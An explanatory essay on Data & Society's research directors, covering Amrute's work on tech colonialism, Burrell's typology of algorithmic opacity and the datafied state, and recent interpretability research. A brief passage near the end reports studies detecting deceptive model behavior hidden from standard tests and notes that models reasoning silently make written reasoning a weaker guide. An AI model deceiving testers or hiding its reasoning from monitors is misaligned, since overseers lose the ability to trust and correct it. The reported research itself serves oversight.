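# Data &amp; Society's directors of research: Sareeta Amrute, Jenna Burrell and Alice Marwick

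## The creation of the post and Sareeta Amrute's directorship, 2018 to 2021

Data & Society is an independent nonprofit research institute in New York that studies the social effects of data-centric technologies, automation and AI. The technology scholar danah boyd, who spells her name in lower case, conceived it in 2013, and it launched publicly in 2014. By October 2022, when boyd stepped down as president of its board, it had about forty staff working in research, strategy, communications and policy (Data & Society, 2022).

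Data & Society had no director of research until it finished a round of strategic planning at the end of 2018. It then named Sareeta Amrute, an associate professor of anthropology at the University of Washington, as the first, starting in January 2019 (Data & Society, 2018). The director of research is the senior scholar who guides the research agenda, mentors the researchers and is responsible for the quality of their work. According to Data & Society's job notice of September 2021, the director mentors every researcher, either personally or by setting up mentoring arrangements, and manages the two to five researchers who don't belong to a program. The director also oversees the team that takes manuscripts through editing and publication, and advises the executive director and the board on research topics.

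Other people decide much of the research agenda, and a new director of research inherits existing programs, staff and grants. Janet Haven, the executive director, ran the whole institute and set its strategy with the board, which also oversees the finances. Each standing research program has its own director, and when Data & Society (2024) appointed one, Haven called program directors critical to steering the research. Funders also influence the agenda. The Mellon Foundation's grant page, *Data & Society Research Institute, Inc* (2023), lists $1,000,000 over 24 months for one program, Trustworthy Infrastructures, and for a repository of sociotechnical knowledge, meaning knowledge of technologies together with the people and institutions around them.

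In June 2021, with Amrute about to leave the post, the institute explained that the job rotates. Data & Society's *Announcing Our Next Director of Research; Search for 2022-24 Role* describes a post held for a fixed period by a senior academic with tenure, a permanent university appointment. The arrangement relies on the academic custom of letting tenured professors take leave. Each change of director is also supposed to bring in a different discipline and a different network of scholars. Amrute is an anthropologist, and her successor, Jenna Burrell, is a sociologist who came on leave from the University of California, Berkeley. The institute had announced no end date when it appointed Amrute, so it may have settled on rotation only later. The drawback is that research is slow, and a director who stays two or three years may leave before her own projects come out, as Amrute did.

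### Indian programmers in Berlin

Amrute arrived with a prize-winning book, *Encoding Race, Encoding Class* (2016), and much of what she later built at the institute takes up its questions. The book follows software workers from India who had taken short contracts in Berlin. They came on a visa known as the German green card, which Chancellor Gerhard Schröder announced in February 2000 and which, unlike the American green card, did not lead to permanent residence. Of the 14,876 programmers who used it, a quarter came from India, more than from any other country. Jürgen Rüttgers, a Christian Democrat, campaigned against the scheme with the slogan *Kinder statt Inder*, "children instead of Indians".

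The book opens with a programmer Amrute calls Meenakshi. She was twenty-five when her project ended and she lost her job, and she had six months to find another. For a time she dressed for the office every morning, left the flat, and came back to search job ads once her flatmate had gone. When the Foreigners' Office threatened to expel her, she flew home, telling only the flatmate.

Amrute did eighteen months of fieldwork between 2002 and 2004 and went back for three months in 2006. She interviewed more than fifty Indian programmers, twenty-two of them women, and another thirty-two managers and programmers of several nationalities. About twenty of the Indian programmers became a core group, and she shadowed six of them at work. She also observed five firms over extended periods. Getting into offices was hard because many programmers feared their bosses would think they were wasting time by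 talking to an anthropologist, and some managers worried about trade secrets. So she spent long hours with the core group after work, at dinners and on outings, and much of her argument comes from that time.

Amrute criticizes theorists of "cognitive labor", work that produces ideas, software and services, because they tend to imagine the worker as a mind with no particular body. She argues that employers, politicians and colleagues constantly judged the programmers by their bodies, taking skin color, accent, dress and even smell as signs of how a person would work. She calls this racialization, and in her account it begins when people ask whether skill at programming is fixed in certain kinds of bodies.

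Commentators in Germany held up the figure of the Indian programmer as a model to Europeans whose work habits they wanted to reform. The figure also helped justify giving migrants worse terms than their European colleagues, and it encouraged firms to expect Indian staff to supply ideas they could sell. But in India these programmers belonged to a rising middle class that treated a job abroad as proof of success, which helps explain why Meenakshi kept her trouble secret for so long.

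The programmers also resisted. In an interview with the anthropologist Ilana Gershon (2017), *Sareeta Amrute on her new book, Encoding Race, Encoding Class*, Amrute explained that firms divided projects into creative parts and "grunt" parts, often along racial lines, and treated the grunts as replaceable. Some grunts wrote bad comments in their code, or none, so that nobody else could take over their part of the project. Amrute calls this, which textbooks would consider poor programming, "inalienable code", after Annette Weiner's studies of Pacific societies in which people keep their most valuable objects out of exchange.

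Leisure was a quieter form of resistance. The programmers tried jogging at five in the morning, as ambitious professionals are supposed to, but late nights at the office made that impossible, so they took walks in the park instead. Amrute groups such pleasures under *eros*, a term she takes from the Italian theorist Bifo Berardi and uses to mean the refusal to let work spread into all of life. This is a large claim to make about walks in the park, and she partly concedes the point, telling Gershon that walking is no perfect utopian practice and that such moments can easily turn into upper-caste and upper-class claims on public space.

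She also answers the objection that "ethnicity" or "culture" would do as well as "race", her main term. She argues that those words describe differences between groups but leave out how people infer an individual's inner qualities from skin, clothes, voice and manner. This is convincing for the scenes she describes, but it stretches "race" to cover so much that the term needs careful handling. By her own account, industrial employers also racialized Irish dockworkers, as passionate men suited to hard labor.

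The evidence is deep but narrow, because most of the programmers were upper-caste Hindus and they worked in one city, on an unusual visa, when the market for their skills was slumping. The review extracts that Duke University Press chose for its page on *Encoding Race, Encoding Class* are favorable. One reviewer, Carol Upadhya, thought the book's most important contribution might be its theoretical extension of the Italian Marxist tradition from which Berardi comes. The book won the Diana Forsythe Prize in 2017 and a prize from the International Convention of Asia Scholars in 2019.

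### Technology ethics and colonialism

The Forsythe Prize led to a short essay on the anthropology blog Platypus, written before Amrute joined the institute, in which she proposed three starting principles for an ethics of technology. The first is that coding is labor and depends on the labor of cleaners, cooks, content moderators and support staff, so programmers should see themselves as part of a larger workforce that might decide together what it works on. The second is that nobody can fully predict the effects of digital technologies. Engineers can test a bridge before it opens, but testing software reveals little about what people will do with it, so firms should keep asking what their products have done to communities and be ready to revise them. The third is that data creates obligations. A company that collects people's data should ask their permission and owes them something in return,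 on terms worked out with them.

As director, Amrute (2019) took this further in *Of Techno-Ethics and Techno-Affects*, published in the journal *Feminist Review*. She argued that digital workers should be included among the designers of algorithmic systems as well as in studies of them. She treats ethics as "attunement", which a list of rules cannot replace. People whose bodies do not fit a workplace's account of itself notice things that others miss, and criticism can start from what they notice.

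Amrute's best-known statement from these years is her opening keynote at the November 2019 meeting of EPIC, a conference for ethnographers who work in and around industry. The institute published the text in February 2020 as Amrute (2020), *Tech Colonialism Today*. In her abstract for the talk, she complained that researchers had listed the harms of computing to one community after another and then argued for inclusion. She considered both approaches important but thought they cast people as victims and left the larger pattern unexplained.

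She first identified the features of a colonial relationship from history, chiefly that of the East India Company, a private trading firm with its own army that governed Indian territory until the British government took direct control in 1858. She then looked for the same features in the technology industry.

| Mark | Under colonial rule | In the technology industry |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Colonizers presumed their own superiority | A small, similar group, mostly in Silicon Valley, believes itself best placed to manage human life by algorithm |
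| Extraction | Tribute, taxes, looted wealth, plantation crops | Minerals for hardware, botanical knowledge for drugs, personal data |
| Exploitation | Labor under direct or indirect state violence | Outsourced programming, gig work, online piecework |
| Uneven consequences and "malevolent paternalism" | Subjects bore the risks of new technology and had no full part in designing "solutions" made in their name | Facial recognition that fails on darker skin; software that rates Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones |

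She concluded that the relationship is colonial, but that the old theory needs some amendments. Companies and states are now even more entangled. Former colonies such as India, and regional powers such as China and Israel, export technologies of control themselves. The global South is no longer in one place, since people in its position also live inside rich countries.

The test is the talk's weak point. Many industries, including garment-making, involve hierarchy, extraction and exploitation, and Amrute gives no example of a harsh but non-colonial industry for comparison. She is stronger on who gets to count as an inventor. She cites Lilly Irani's study of designers in India who found excess fluoride in village water but had to keep improving a filter that already worked, because fluoride was outside their project.

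Published criticism aimed at Amrute by name seems to be scarce. The nearest thing is a disagreement she started with Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who had proposed the idea of "data colonialism", which centers on the extraction of personal data for profit. Amrute agreed that this matters but objected that relying on the idea too heavily hides the mines, the outsourced labor and the particular place of formerly colonized countries. In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, Couldry and Mejias (2021) held to their thesis. They compared it with neighboring approaches, including work on racism and data, and argued that together these offer something distinctive. On that reading, the two sides differ mostly in emphasis. The difference still affects a research agenda, because someone who follows Amrute will spend more time on workers and minerals and less on terms of service.

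She ended the talk by advising people inside companies to refuse harmful work, as Google staff had done over Project Maven, a military drone contract. They could also share what they knew and warn others away from compromised places. She said many of the tools for undoing tech colonialism already exist in the global South, and pointed to Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori network in New Zealand that works to keep the knowledge in Māori data under tribal control.

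### What she built, and when

Race was the first of Amrute's concerns to shape an institute program. Data & Society already hosted visiting faculty fellows, and in June 2020 it welcomed two whose expertise, as Amrute described it, included journalism, art, activism and Black thought (Data & Society, 2020). For the next round, she devoted the program to race and technology. Data & Society's *Call for 2020-2021 Faculty Fellows*, which closed on December 16, 2020, offered two scholars ten-month fellowships starting in September 2021, each with $25,000 and up to $5,000 for project costs. Some of the suggested questions were about harm, such as how race becomes a category in data-driven systems. Others were close to the themes of the Berlin book, such as what might be learned from Black, Latinx and Indigenous digital practices about repurposing systems "for pleasure, community, and activism."

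Amrute designed this fellowship as director, but she had handed the post to Burrell by the time the first fellows were due to start. She kept running the fellowship from her next job at the institute. The theme stayed the same for at least one more round. In *Data & Society Call for 2022-2023 faculty fellows*, Burrell (2021) asked for work on race, technology and the state. Data & Society (2022) chose Lindsey Cameron, who studies gig work, and Christina Harrington, who studies how older African Americans use voice technologies.

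The work on AI in the "majority world" also spanned the change of directors. The Bangladeshi photographer Shahidul Alam coined the phrase for the countries where most people live, outside the wealthy global North. Data & Society's *Press & Announcements* list includes an online storytelling workshop on AI in the global South under July 2021, when Amrute was still director. The workshop took place that October, after she had left the post. It led to *Parables of AI in/from the Majority World*, an anthology of stories from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia edited by Singh, Lara Guzmán and Davison (2022). Amrute appears only in its acknowledgments.

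In September 2022, a year after Amrute left the post, she, Singh and Lara Guzmán published *A Primer on AI in/from the Majority World*. It sorts more than 160 books, articles, podcasts and lectures into twelve categories under three themes: conditions on the ground, the structures that mediate them, and the stories people tell about them. The primer argues that the majority world offers a standpoint from which to think about AI, as well as examples to collect, and that its technology deserves study in its own right rather than as a late copy of California's. It is a constructive counterpart to her talk on colonialism.

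Trustworthy Infrastructures, the research program she founded, also dates from after her directorship. The institute's earlier media manipulation team, which followed the approach of a 2017 report co-written by Alice Marwick, treated disinformation as a threat to track and counter. With a grant announced by the City University of New York (CUNY), it planned to expand a casebook of manipulation tactics and a unit for rapid response to disinformation campaigns. In Data & Society's *Our Critical Moment* (2022), Haven described Amrute's program as a move away from trying to "solve for" disinformation. Its researchers would work with communities to study how those communities already make their online lives secure.

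In *Trustworthy Infrastructures*, Amrute (2022) introduced the program by claiming that many technological systems invite mistrust by design. On social media, she wrote, advertising-driven business models, inadequate policies and algorithms tuned for engagement combine with politics to reduce trust in institutions. In an August 2022 interview, *Tech, Power, and Inequality in a Global Context*, Amrute (2022) described activists in South Africa, Singapore, Canada and elsewhere who talk to one another through a single platform. They know that social media companies protect people poorly and often cooperate with governments, and they increasingly regard community-based cybersecurity as critical.

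A workshop in March 2024 led to the program's fullest statement, the anthology *Trust Issues* (Amrute, Caplan and colleagues, 2025). In her introduction, Amrute argues that people move their trust from one object to another, rather than holding a stock of it that fills up or runs down. When they lose faith in an institution, they often place it in a community, for better or worse. So asking whether a given technology is trustworthy misses much of what matters. In the chapter on information, she and her co-authors propose "good enough information", which meets the threshold for a decision while everyone understands that it may need revision. The idea is attractive, but it leaves open who sets the threshold, which is the hard part of a dispute over a census or a deepfake (a convincing AI-made image or recording of a real person).

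### Research by others in the same years

Data & Society's research agenda was broader than Amrute's interests. Its July 2020 advertisement for a policy director listed its research topics as content moderation and platform accountability, workplace surveillance and management by algorithm, and the place of individual and group harms in national data policies (Data & Society, 2020).

A different group, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2021), published a major report, *Assembling Accountability*, on June 29, 2021, weeks before Amrute handed over the directorship. The report is about the algorithmic impact assessment, a structured study of the harms an automated system may cause, made so that others can hold someone accountable for them. The researchers examined how environmental, privacy and human rights assessments work and identified ten components that any such process needs. According to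 Data & Society's summary, these include a source of legitimacy, public consultation and a means of redress.

An assessor can only measure what the process has defined as an impact, and people may suffer harms that the definition leaves out. *Assembling Accountability* therefore examines how each component of its framework could widen the gap between measured impacts and actual harms. It does not recommend one arrangement of the components.

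In the EPIC talk, Amrute urged technology workers to refuse and to organize, while Moss and colleagues wrote for regulators, advocates and companies that want a procedure they can carry out. The two lines of work overlap in places. Amrute's blog essay had already asked firms to keep checking what their products do to communities, and Ranjit Singh, who co-wrote the report, later wrote the primer with her. As director, Amrute was responsible for the quality of research like this report, but others developed its argument and wrote it.

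### After the directorship

Amrute left the post for a fellowship at the Russell Sage Foundation that began in September 2021. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Sareeta Amrute*, her project was about how Asian American and Asian immigrant organizations build solidarity among themselves and with other movements, including the Movement for Black Lives and campaigns against caste discrimination. She stayed at Data & Society throughout as principal researcher, and led the Trustworthy Infrastructures program until Maia Woluchem took over in May 2024. The program's main focus has since become data centers and energy infrastructure, and their effects on land, labor and democracy in the places that host them, according to Data & Society's *Trustworthy Infrastructures* page.

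In March 2025, Data & Society (2025) made Amrute an affiliate, an outside collaborator whose status the institute reviews each year. She is now an associate professor of strategic design and management at Parsons, part of The New School in New York. On The New School's *Sareeta Amrute* page, she describes the Lab for AI, Ethics, and Creative Labor, which she runs there with Andrew Shea. The lab brings students together with people who work in writing, performance and the arts to find ways to protect their livelihoods and craft.

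## Jenna Burrell's account of opacity in machine learning

When Jenna Burrell succeeded Amrute in August 2021, she was already known for *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), a paper she had written at Berkeley. It was published in *Big Data & Society*, an academic journal that is separate from the institute despite its name. The paper deals with software that classifies and ranks, such as spam filters, search engines, and systems that score credit or detect card fraud. Burrell called such software opaque because the people it classifies rarely have any concrete sense of how or why it reached its result, and may not know what data it used.

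Critics often blamed corporate secrecy for the opacity of algorithms. Burrell argued that secrecy is one of three forms of opacity, and that anyone who wants to prevent harm has to know which form they are dealing with. She drew on the computer science literature and ran and altered some code herself, which she called a lightweight code audit.

### Secrecy, technical illiteracy and scale

Companies and states keep some systems secret on purpose. A search company hides its ranking rules from competitors and from website owners who would use them to push their pages up the results. Burrell accepted that some of this secrecy is legitimate, since a spam filter with published rules would soon stop working. But she also cited the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's charge that firms use secrecy to avoid regulation and hide manipulation or discrimination. The remedy is to open the code to scrutiny, by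 regulation if necessary. If publishing the code would do harm, a trusted auditor can examine it in confidence.

Disclosing code does little for most people, because they can't read it. Burrell called this "opacity as technical illiteracy." If a lender published the program behind its credit score, a typical applicant would learn almost nothing from it. Burrell's remedy is education, so that more of the public can evaluate and criticize these systems themselves. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), which uses a similar typology by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, notes that governments and judges can also turn to experts. However, even people who can read code can't inspect it if a company refuses to show it to them.

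Burrell's remaining form of opacity, the opacity of scale, comes from the way machine learning works once it is big enough to be useful. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which builds on Burrell's paper, points out that a person competent to understand a model in principle may be unable to in practice because it has so many connections and weights.

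Burrell attributed the opacity of scale to a mismatch between mathematical optimization over very many dimensions and the way people reason and find meaning. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, calls this "cognitive mismatch" and uses the word "opacity" only for it, which drops the distinction she was trying to draw.

Burrell had no complete remedy for this form of opacity. Designers can avoid machine learning in critical areas, reduce the number of inputs, show users part of the logic, or test results for discrimination without examining how the model works. None of these measures overcomes secrecy, because a firm can hide a simple model as easily as a complicated one. Burrell therefore expected that addressing opacity would take a combination of audits, more transparent alternatives, public education and better training for the people who write consequential code.

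### The spam filter

Burrell described machine learning as having two parts. A learner goes through examples that people have already labeled, in this case as spam or legitimate mail, and adjusts numerical weights until they separate the two groups well. A classifier then applies those weights to new messages. Her filter was a support vector machine, a method that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the groups. It treated each email as a "bag of words", ignoring word order.

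The weights below and the threshold of 2.5 are invented. A message that scores above the threshold counts as spam. Words not listed have a weight of zero.

| Word | Invented weight |
|---|---|
| click | +1.4 |
| money | +1.1 |
| dear | +0.6 |
| please | +0.3 |
| meeting | −1.5 |

The message "Dear friend, please click here to receive the money" has a sum of 0.6 + 0.3 + 1.4 + 1.1 = 3.4, so the filter marks it as spam. The arithmetic explains much of the decision, since "click" contributed most, and without it the sum would be 2.0 and the message would get through.

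Suppose the treasurer of a residents' association writes, "Dear neighbors, please click here to send the money for the roof." This also adds up to 3.4 and goes to the spam folder. If she adds "before the meeting", the sum falls to 1.9 and her neighbors receive it. A swindler could add the same words, which is why filter operators keep the weights secret. The sum doesn't measure whether the sender is honest or show why "click" weighs 1.4. That weight depends on all the training messages and on the weights of the other words.

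Burrell tried her filter on a "Nigerian 419" email, in which a stranger offers a share of an enormous sum. People recognize the plot as a familiar kind of fraud, but the filter has only word weights. She also discussed Gmail's one-sentence explanations for putting messages in the spam folder. In her view, a short list of criteria like this is "at best incomplete and at worst false reassurance." For example, if a message contained a hundred more words that the invented filter weighted at 0.03 each, they would add 3.0 to its score. That would be enough to mark the message as spam, but none of those words would appear in a list of the four that count most toward spam.

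### The network that reads handwriting

Burrell's other case was a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. One such network takes images of 20 by 20 pixels, so it has 400 inputs, each a number for the shade of one pixel. Each of its 25 hidden units multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Ten output units, one for each digit, do the same with the 25 hidden values. The network's answer is the digit whose unit has the highest output.

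The first step needs 400 × 25 = 10,000 weights and 25 biases. The second needs 25 × 10 = 250 weights and 10 biases. The total is 10,285 parameters.

The code that does all this is short, and a competent programmer can read it in minutes. But it contains only instructions to multiply, add and squeeze. No line describes a 7, and the same code could sort different images if its parameters were changed. The parameters contain whatever distinguishes a 7 from a 1, and each pixel affects every output through all 25 hidden units at once.

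When Burrell looked at a picture of the hidden units' weights, she did not find parts a person might name, such as a horizontal bar, a closed oval or a diagonal line. She thought this unsurprising, since programmers use machine learning for tasks where explicit rules work badly. These were also easy cases, because each input was a recognizable word or pixel. Many systems first combine their inputs mathematically, so the weights no longer correspond to anything with a name.

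Two small examples can show that readable code may not reveal the reason for a decision, but they leave open how much researchers might recover with better tools and more effort.

### Objections

According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the opacity of deep networks has led some researchers to reject ever larger models in favor of smaller, more interpretable ones. This works well where a short scorecard predicts about as accurately as a network, and a lender that still uses the network in that case has chosen to be opaque. It helps less with open-ended language, where small models do much worse. The Stanford linguist Chris Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, disputes the broader assumption that quality and interpretability must conflict.

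Others would keep the complicated model and add an explanation. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that explanations can address both technical illiteracy and the mismatch with human reasoning, though secrecy may remain hard to solve. But someone still has to check that the explanation matches what the model computed, and the company usually controls access to the model.

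People are opaque too. A loan officer may not know why she distrusted an applicant, and the reasons she gives may be rationalizations. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) discusses computational reliabilism, the view that researchers may believe an algorithm's results if it produces trustworthy ones most of the time, whether or not they understand it. Astronomers can test an imaging method on simulated data where they know the right answer, but a lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Reliability on average also gives a refused applicant no grounds for challenging the decision in her own case, whereas she can at least question an official and appeal. It is fair to warn against holding machines to a standard that people fail, but reasons are still necessary.

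The most damaging objection is that Burrell's three forms concern what people can know, while power enters mainly through secrecy and the call for regulation. A tenant who learns why a screening program rejected her still has no apartment unless some law or institution lets her contest the decision. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) includes power in a rival typology, in which "shallow" opacity concerns power structures, "standard" opacity concerns the processing method, and "deep" opacity concerns what the data may reveal under new methods or with additional data. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) keeps Burrell's principle that different forms need different remedies but applies it to the governance of AI. One of the forms it adds arises when a company regulates itself, a problem that better-informed outsiders would not fix. Burrell later moved toward the concern with power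 in an argument about domination.

### What interpretability research has changed

Researchers have since reduced the opacity of scale in places, but have not removed it from any leading model. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that outsiders were right to be concerned that developers do not understand how their own creations work. Models have also grown. Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, has about three million times as many parameters as the handwriting network.

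Mechanistic interpretability tries to close this gap by working out which computations inside a network produce its behavior. Its best results concern narrow tasks, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains. They provide the kind of reasons Burrell could not find in the hidden units she examined. Induction heads, for example, are components that continue a pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what came after it. Researchers have also traced how a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some components detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining one.

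Wider coverage is harder to achieve. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) examines a method from Anthropic that replaces a language model with a more interpretable substitute and traces the steps to an answer. The method gave interpretable graphs for only about 35% of prompts, and the substitute missed large parts of the computation.

Even a careful explanation may be incomplete. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe small networks trained on operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. One team explained the learned algorithm, a second argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third found both incomplete and proposed a broader account. Barez and colleagues also cite work in which researchers used a model's internal activity to detect deceptive behavior hidden from standard tests, which is useful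 to an auditor even without a full explanation.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a more direct approach, which may also help with technical illiteracy. It turns a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output, into ordinary English. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, warns that the decoded text can contain false claims and varies with the layer examined, so auditors need independent confirmation. Burrell's worry about false reassurance therefore applies to this method almost unchanged.

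Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire makes the boldest challenge to her account. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he now estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) in Qwen3-32B have one main function. He argues that many neurons that seem to detect a jumble of things developed by reasonable steps. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds.

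*Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. The two figures measure different things. Even with a label for each neuron, explaining a decision also requires knowing how thousands of neurons combined to produce it. If Cammarata is right, though, poor tools and model design account for more of Burrell's mismatch than she supposed.

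Secrecy limits how far his hypothesis can be tested. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but points out that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether its techniques apply to models with unpublished architectures.

Two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain everything. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic toward immediate safety work. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its predecessors at solving problems this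 way, which makes a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to how it reached an answer.

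## Jenna Burrell's directorship, 2021 to 2024

Data & Society hired Burrell for one year, from August 2021 to August 2022, while she was on leave from Berkeley's School of Information. In the same announcement, it opened the search for her successor, who was to start in the fall of 2022 and stay two or three years. Board member Charlton McIlwain led the search committee.

No successor started that fall. On September 21, 2022, Haven still called Burrell the director of research and said she would edit a collection of essays over the coming year. By April 2024 Burrell had left the post. The contributors' notes in Data & Society's *Keywords of the Datafied State*, the collection Haven had described, list her as an affiliate who "previously served" as director.

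The institute does not seem to have announced why it kept her on, when she left or who took over her duties. The contributors' notes describe Patrick Davison, the associate director of research, as ensuring the quality of all the institute's research, which is part of the director's job, but they don't call him acting director. The institute appointed Alice Marwick in September 2024, after at least five months without a director of research.

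Burrell also seems to have given up her Berkeley professorship. The 2021 announcement described her as a professor on leave, while Tech Policy Press' *Jenna Burrell*, a profile written while she was director, refers to her Berkeley job in the past tense. If she did give it up, the rotation did not work as planned in her case, since directors were expected to return to their universities.

Burrell has a first degree in computer science and a doctorate in sociology. Her book *Invisible Users* (2012) is about young people who used internet cafes in urban Ghana, many of them to meet foreigners online. At Berkeley she co-directed the Algorithmic Fairness and Opacity Group, in which faculty and students from across the campus studied how to design, use or regulate algorithmic systems more fairly. When she joined the institute, she was writing a second book, about rural communities that host fiber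 optic cables and data centers.

### The coding elite

Burrell's most influential work of this period, "The Society of Algorithms", appeared in the *Annual Review of Sociology* in July 2021, just before she joined Data & Society. She wrote it with the Berkeley sociologist Marion Fourcade. It surveys other people's research and uses it to argue that algorithms have helped a new class gain power.

Burrell and Fourcade call this class the "coding elite". It includes software developers, technology executives, investors and computer science professors, who often move between these roles. The coding elite controls the digital means of production, meaning the code, data and computers that other businesses and institutions now depend on. It also profits from the work of a "cybertariat", people who label data or moderate content for low pay, or who produce valuable data without pay by using a platform.

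Burrell and Fourcade then discuss the people whom algorithms sort. Schools, hospitals, lenders and courts increasingly make actuarial decisions, judging a person by statistics about people with similar records. Burrell and Fourcade argue that this could change who gets ahead in life. For example, a bank might refuse a young woman a loan because people with short credit histories often default. Without a loan she can't build a longer history, so the next bank is likely to refuse her too. The last part of the article covers communication, where algorithms that select what people see also affect how they associate and think.

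In the blog essay *How is digitization changing work?*, a colleague of Burrell and Fourcade objects to the tone and some of the substance of their argument, including the claim that legitimacy has passed from the professional to the "coder-king". Studies of workplaces give a more mixed picture. Some workers lose control over their jobs, while others keep it, even if the job changes. Sarah Brayne and Claire Maiers, for example, found that police officers and clinicians in neonatal intensive care did not use digital systems as the designers had intended. Programmers may also have little say over what they build, because other people choose the features after talking to customers. The colleague also asks why sociologists, who used to be suspicious of entrenched professions, now want to defend them against software.

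The point about programmers only slightly weakens the argument, since the coding elite includes the executives and investors who decide what to build. The workplace studies weaken it more, because they show that "coder-king" is too sweeping. But the workers who ignored the software had professional standing and some freedom to use their own judgment. A defendant with a high risk score has neither, and can only hope that the judge is skeptical of it. So the claim about power is more convincing for people algorithms score than for the professionals who use the scores.

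### The strategy for 2022 to 2024

Haven cited the article in her September 2022 letter introducing a three-year strategy. Data & Society would focus on governments, communities and social movements instead of big technology companies. Her main reason was that companies could not solve the problems societies faced, and would probably make some of them worse. She did not want the future to depend on what powerful platforms were willing to do.

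"The Society of Algorithms" appears near the end of the letter, in support of a narrower point. Haven took from it that the supposed objectivity of algorithms hides the values and power of those who write the code, and that people can debate those values once they recognize them. This doesn't by itself justify studying governments, since a reader of the article might just as well conclude that researchers should look harder at the coding elite. The strategy makes more sense as a search for whoever could limit that elite's power, which a government can do by regulating technology companies and by refusing to buy from them.

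Teams led by people other than Burrell carried out much of the strategy. Amrute's Trustworthy Infrastructures program worked with communities, and the AI on the Ground team was developing ways to assess the effects of algorithms in the public interest. The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab is part of the second effort, which goes back to the report on impact assessments that Moss and colleagues published before Burrell arrived. Ranjit Singh was working on qualitative methods at the lab by 2024.

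Her own part of the strategy was the "datafied state", meaning government that collects data at scale and uses computational systems to administer and make decisions. She had begun work on it months before Haven's letter. In April 2022, *Conversations on The Datafied State* (Burrell and Singh, 2022) announced a series of discussions with researchers, lawyers, activists, designers and public administrators. Burrell and Singh asked how datafied the state already was and how anyone could find out. The themes of the series were algorithms, automation and surveillance. They were also interested in procurement, because it is harder to tell where the public sector ends when a government buys or commissions its systems from companies.

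Burrell also organized small seminars and ran a series on research methods with the sociologist Tamara K. Nopper. At a workshop that followed, contributors to the planned collection commented on each other's drafts.

### Keywords of the Datafied State

The result was Burrell, Singh and Davison's *Keywords of the Datafied State*, a collection of fifteen essays on terms such as "automation", "digital IDs" and "open data". Its model was Raymond Williams's *Keywords*, which traced changes in British culture and society through the history of particular words.

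Burrell and Singh begin their introduction to *Reimagining the State in a Data-Driven World* by pointing out that states have always collected data. "Statistics" originally meant the science of facts about a state. To explain what has changed, they use two ideas from the sociologist Max Weber. He defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force in its territory, and he described bureaucracy as a system of impersonal rules that exists apart from the officials who apply them.

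Data can strengthen a state in both respects. It can extend the state's force, as when a government uses companies' systems to watch people at and beyond its borders. It can also make administration look more impersonal, as when a computer replaces an official. Burrell and Singh warn that the computer then hides the human judgments built into it, and may apply a rule so rigidly that the result is absurd or cruel.

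They asked each contributor to clarify a concept and its history, explain a term that matters inside government, or take up a term that critics outside government use. They also encouraged academics to write with someone who knew the subject from experience. Carolina Cruz of Brazil's Landless Workers' Movement co-wrote one essay, and Terrell Mosley, who works with people before and after their release from prison in Pennsylvania, co-wrote another.

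The published collection has two essays each on "bureaucracy" and "counterdata". Burrell and Singh wanted to challenge the assumption that such words could or should have a single, conclusive definition. They say they also gave "public interest" to several teams, but the collection has only one essay on it.

The essays on counterdata, which is data that people use to challenge official policies and practices, show what the second definition adds. Seyi Olojo gives historical examples of critics who produced a picture that the authorities had not. In the late nineteenth century Ida B. Wells collected statistics on lynching to show how unjustly and widely it targeted Black men. W. E. B. Du Bois made charts of Black American life that contradicted racist accounts of it.

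Mosley and three academics at Bucknell University, Vanessa Massaro, Darakhshan Mir and Nathan Ryan, re-examine how American prison systems measure recidivism, the rate at which former prisoners reoffend. The authorities already publish this rate, but it depends on what officials decide to count. Suppose a state releases 100 people, and 25 return to prison for new crimes and 15 for breaking parole rules, such as by missing an appointment. The rate is 40% if officials count every return and 25% if they count only new crimes. The records are the same in both cases, but the higher rate makes a much better argument for keeping people locked up.

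Counterdata can fill gaps in the record, as in Olojo's essay, or challenge how existing data is counted, as in the essay on recidivism. A single longer essay could have covered both, but it probably wouldn't have had someone like Mosley as an equal co-author.

The two pieces on bureaucracy differ more in which institutions they cover. Jennifer Raso and Victoria Adelmant, who both teach law, note that "bureaucracy" has become an insult, which it was not for Weber. Ludmila Costhek Abílio, a sociologist who has followed motorcycle couriers in São Paulo for more than ten years, writes with Cruz about platform companies that have taken over functions and services from the state. On their account, studying bureaucracy today requires looking beyond government offices.

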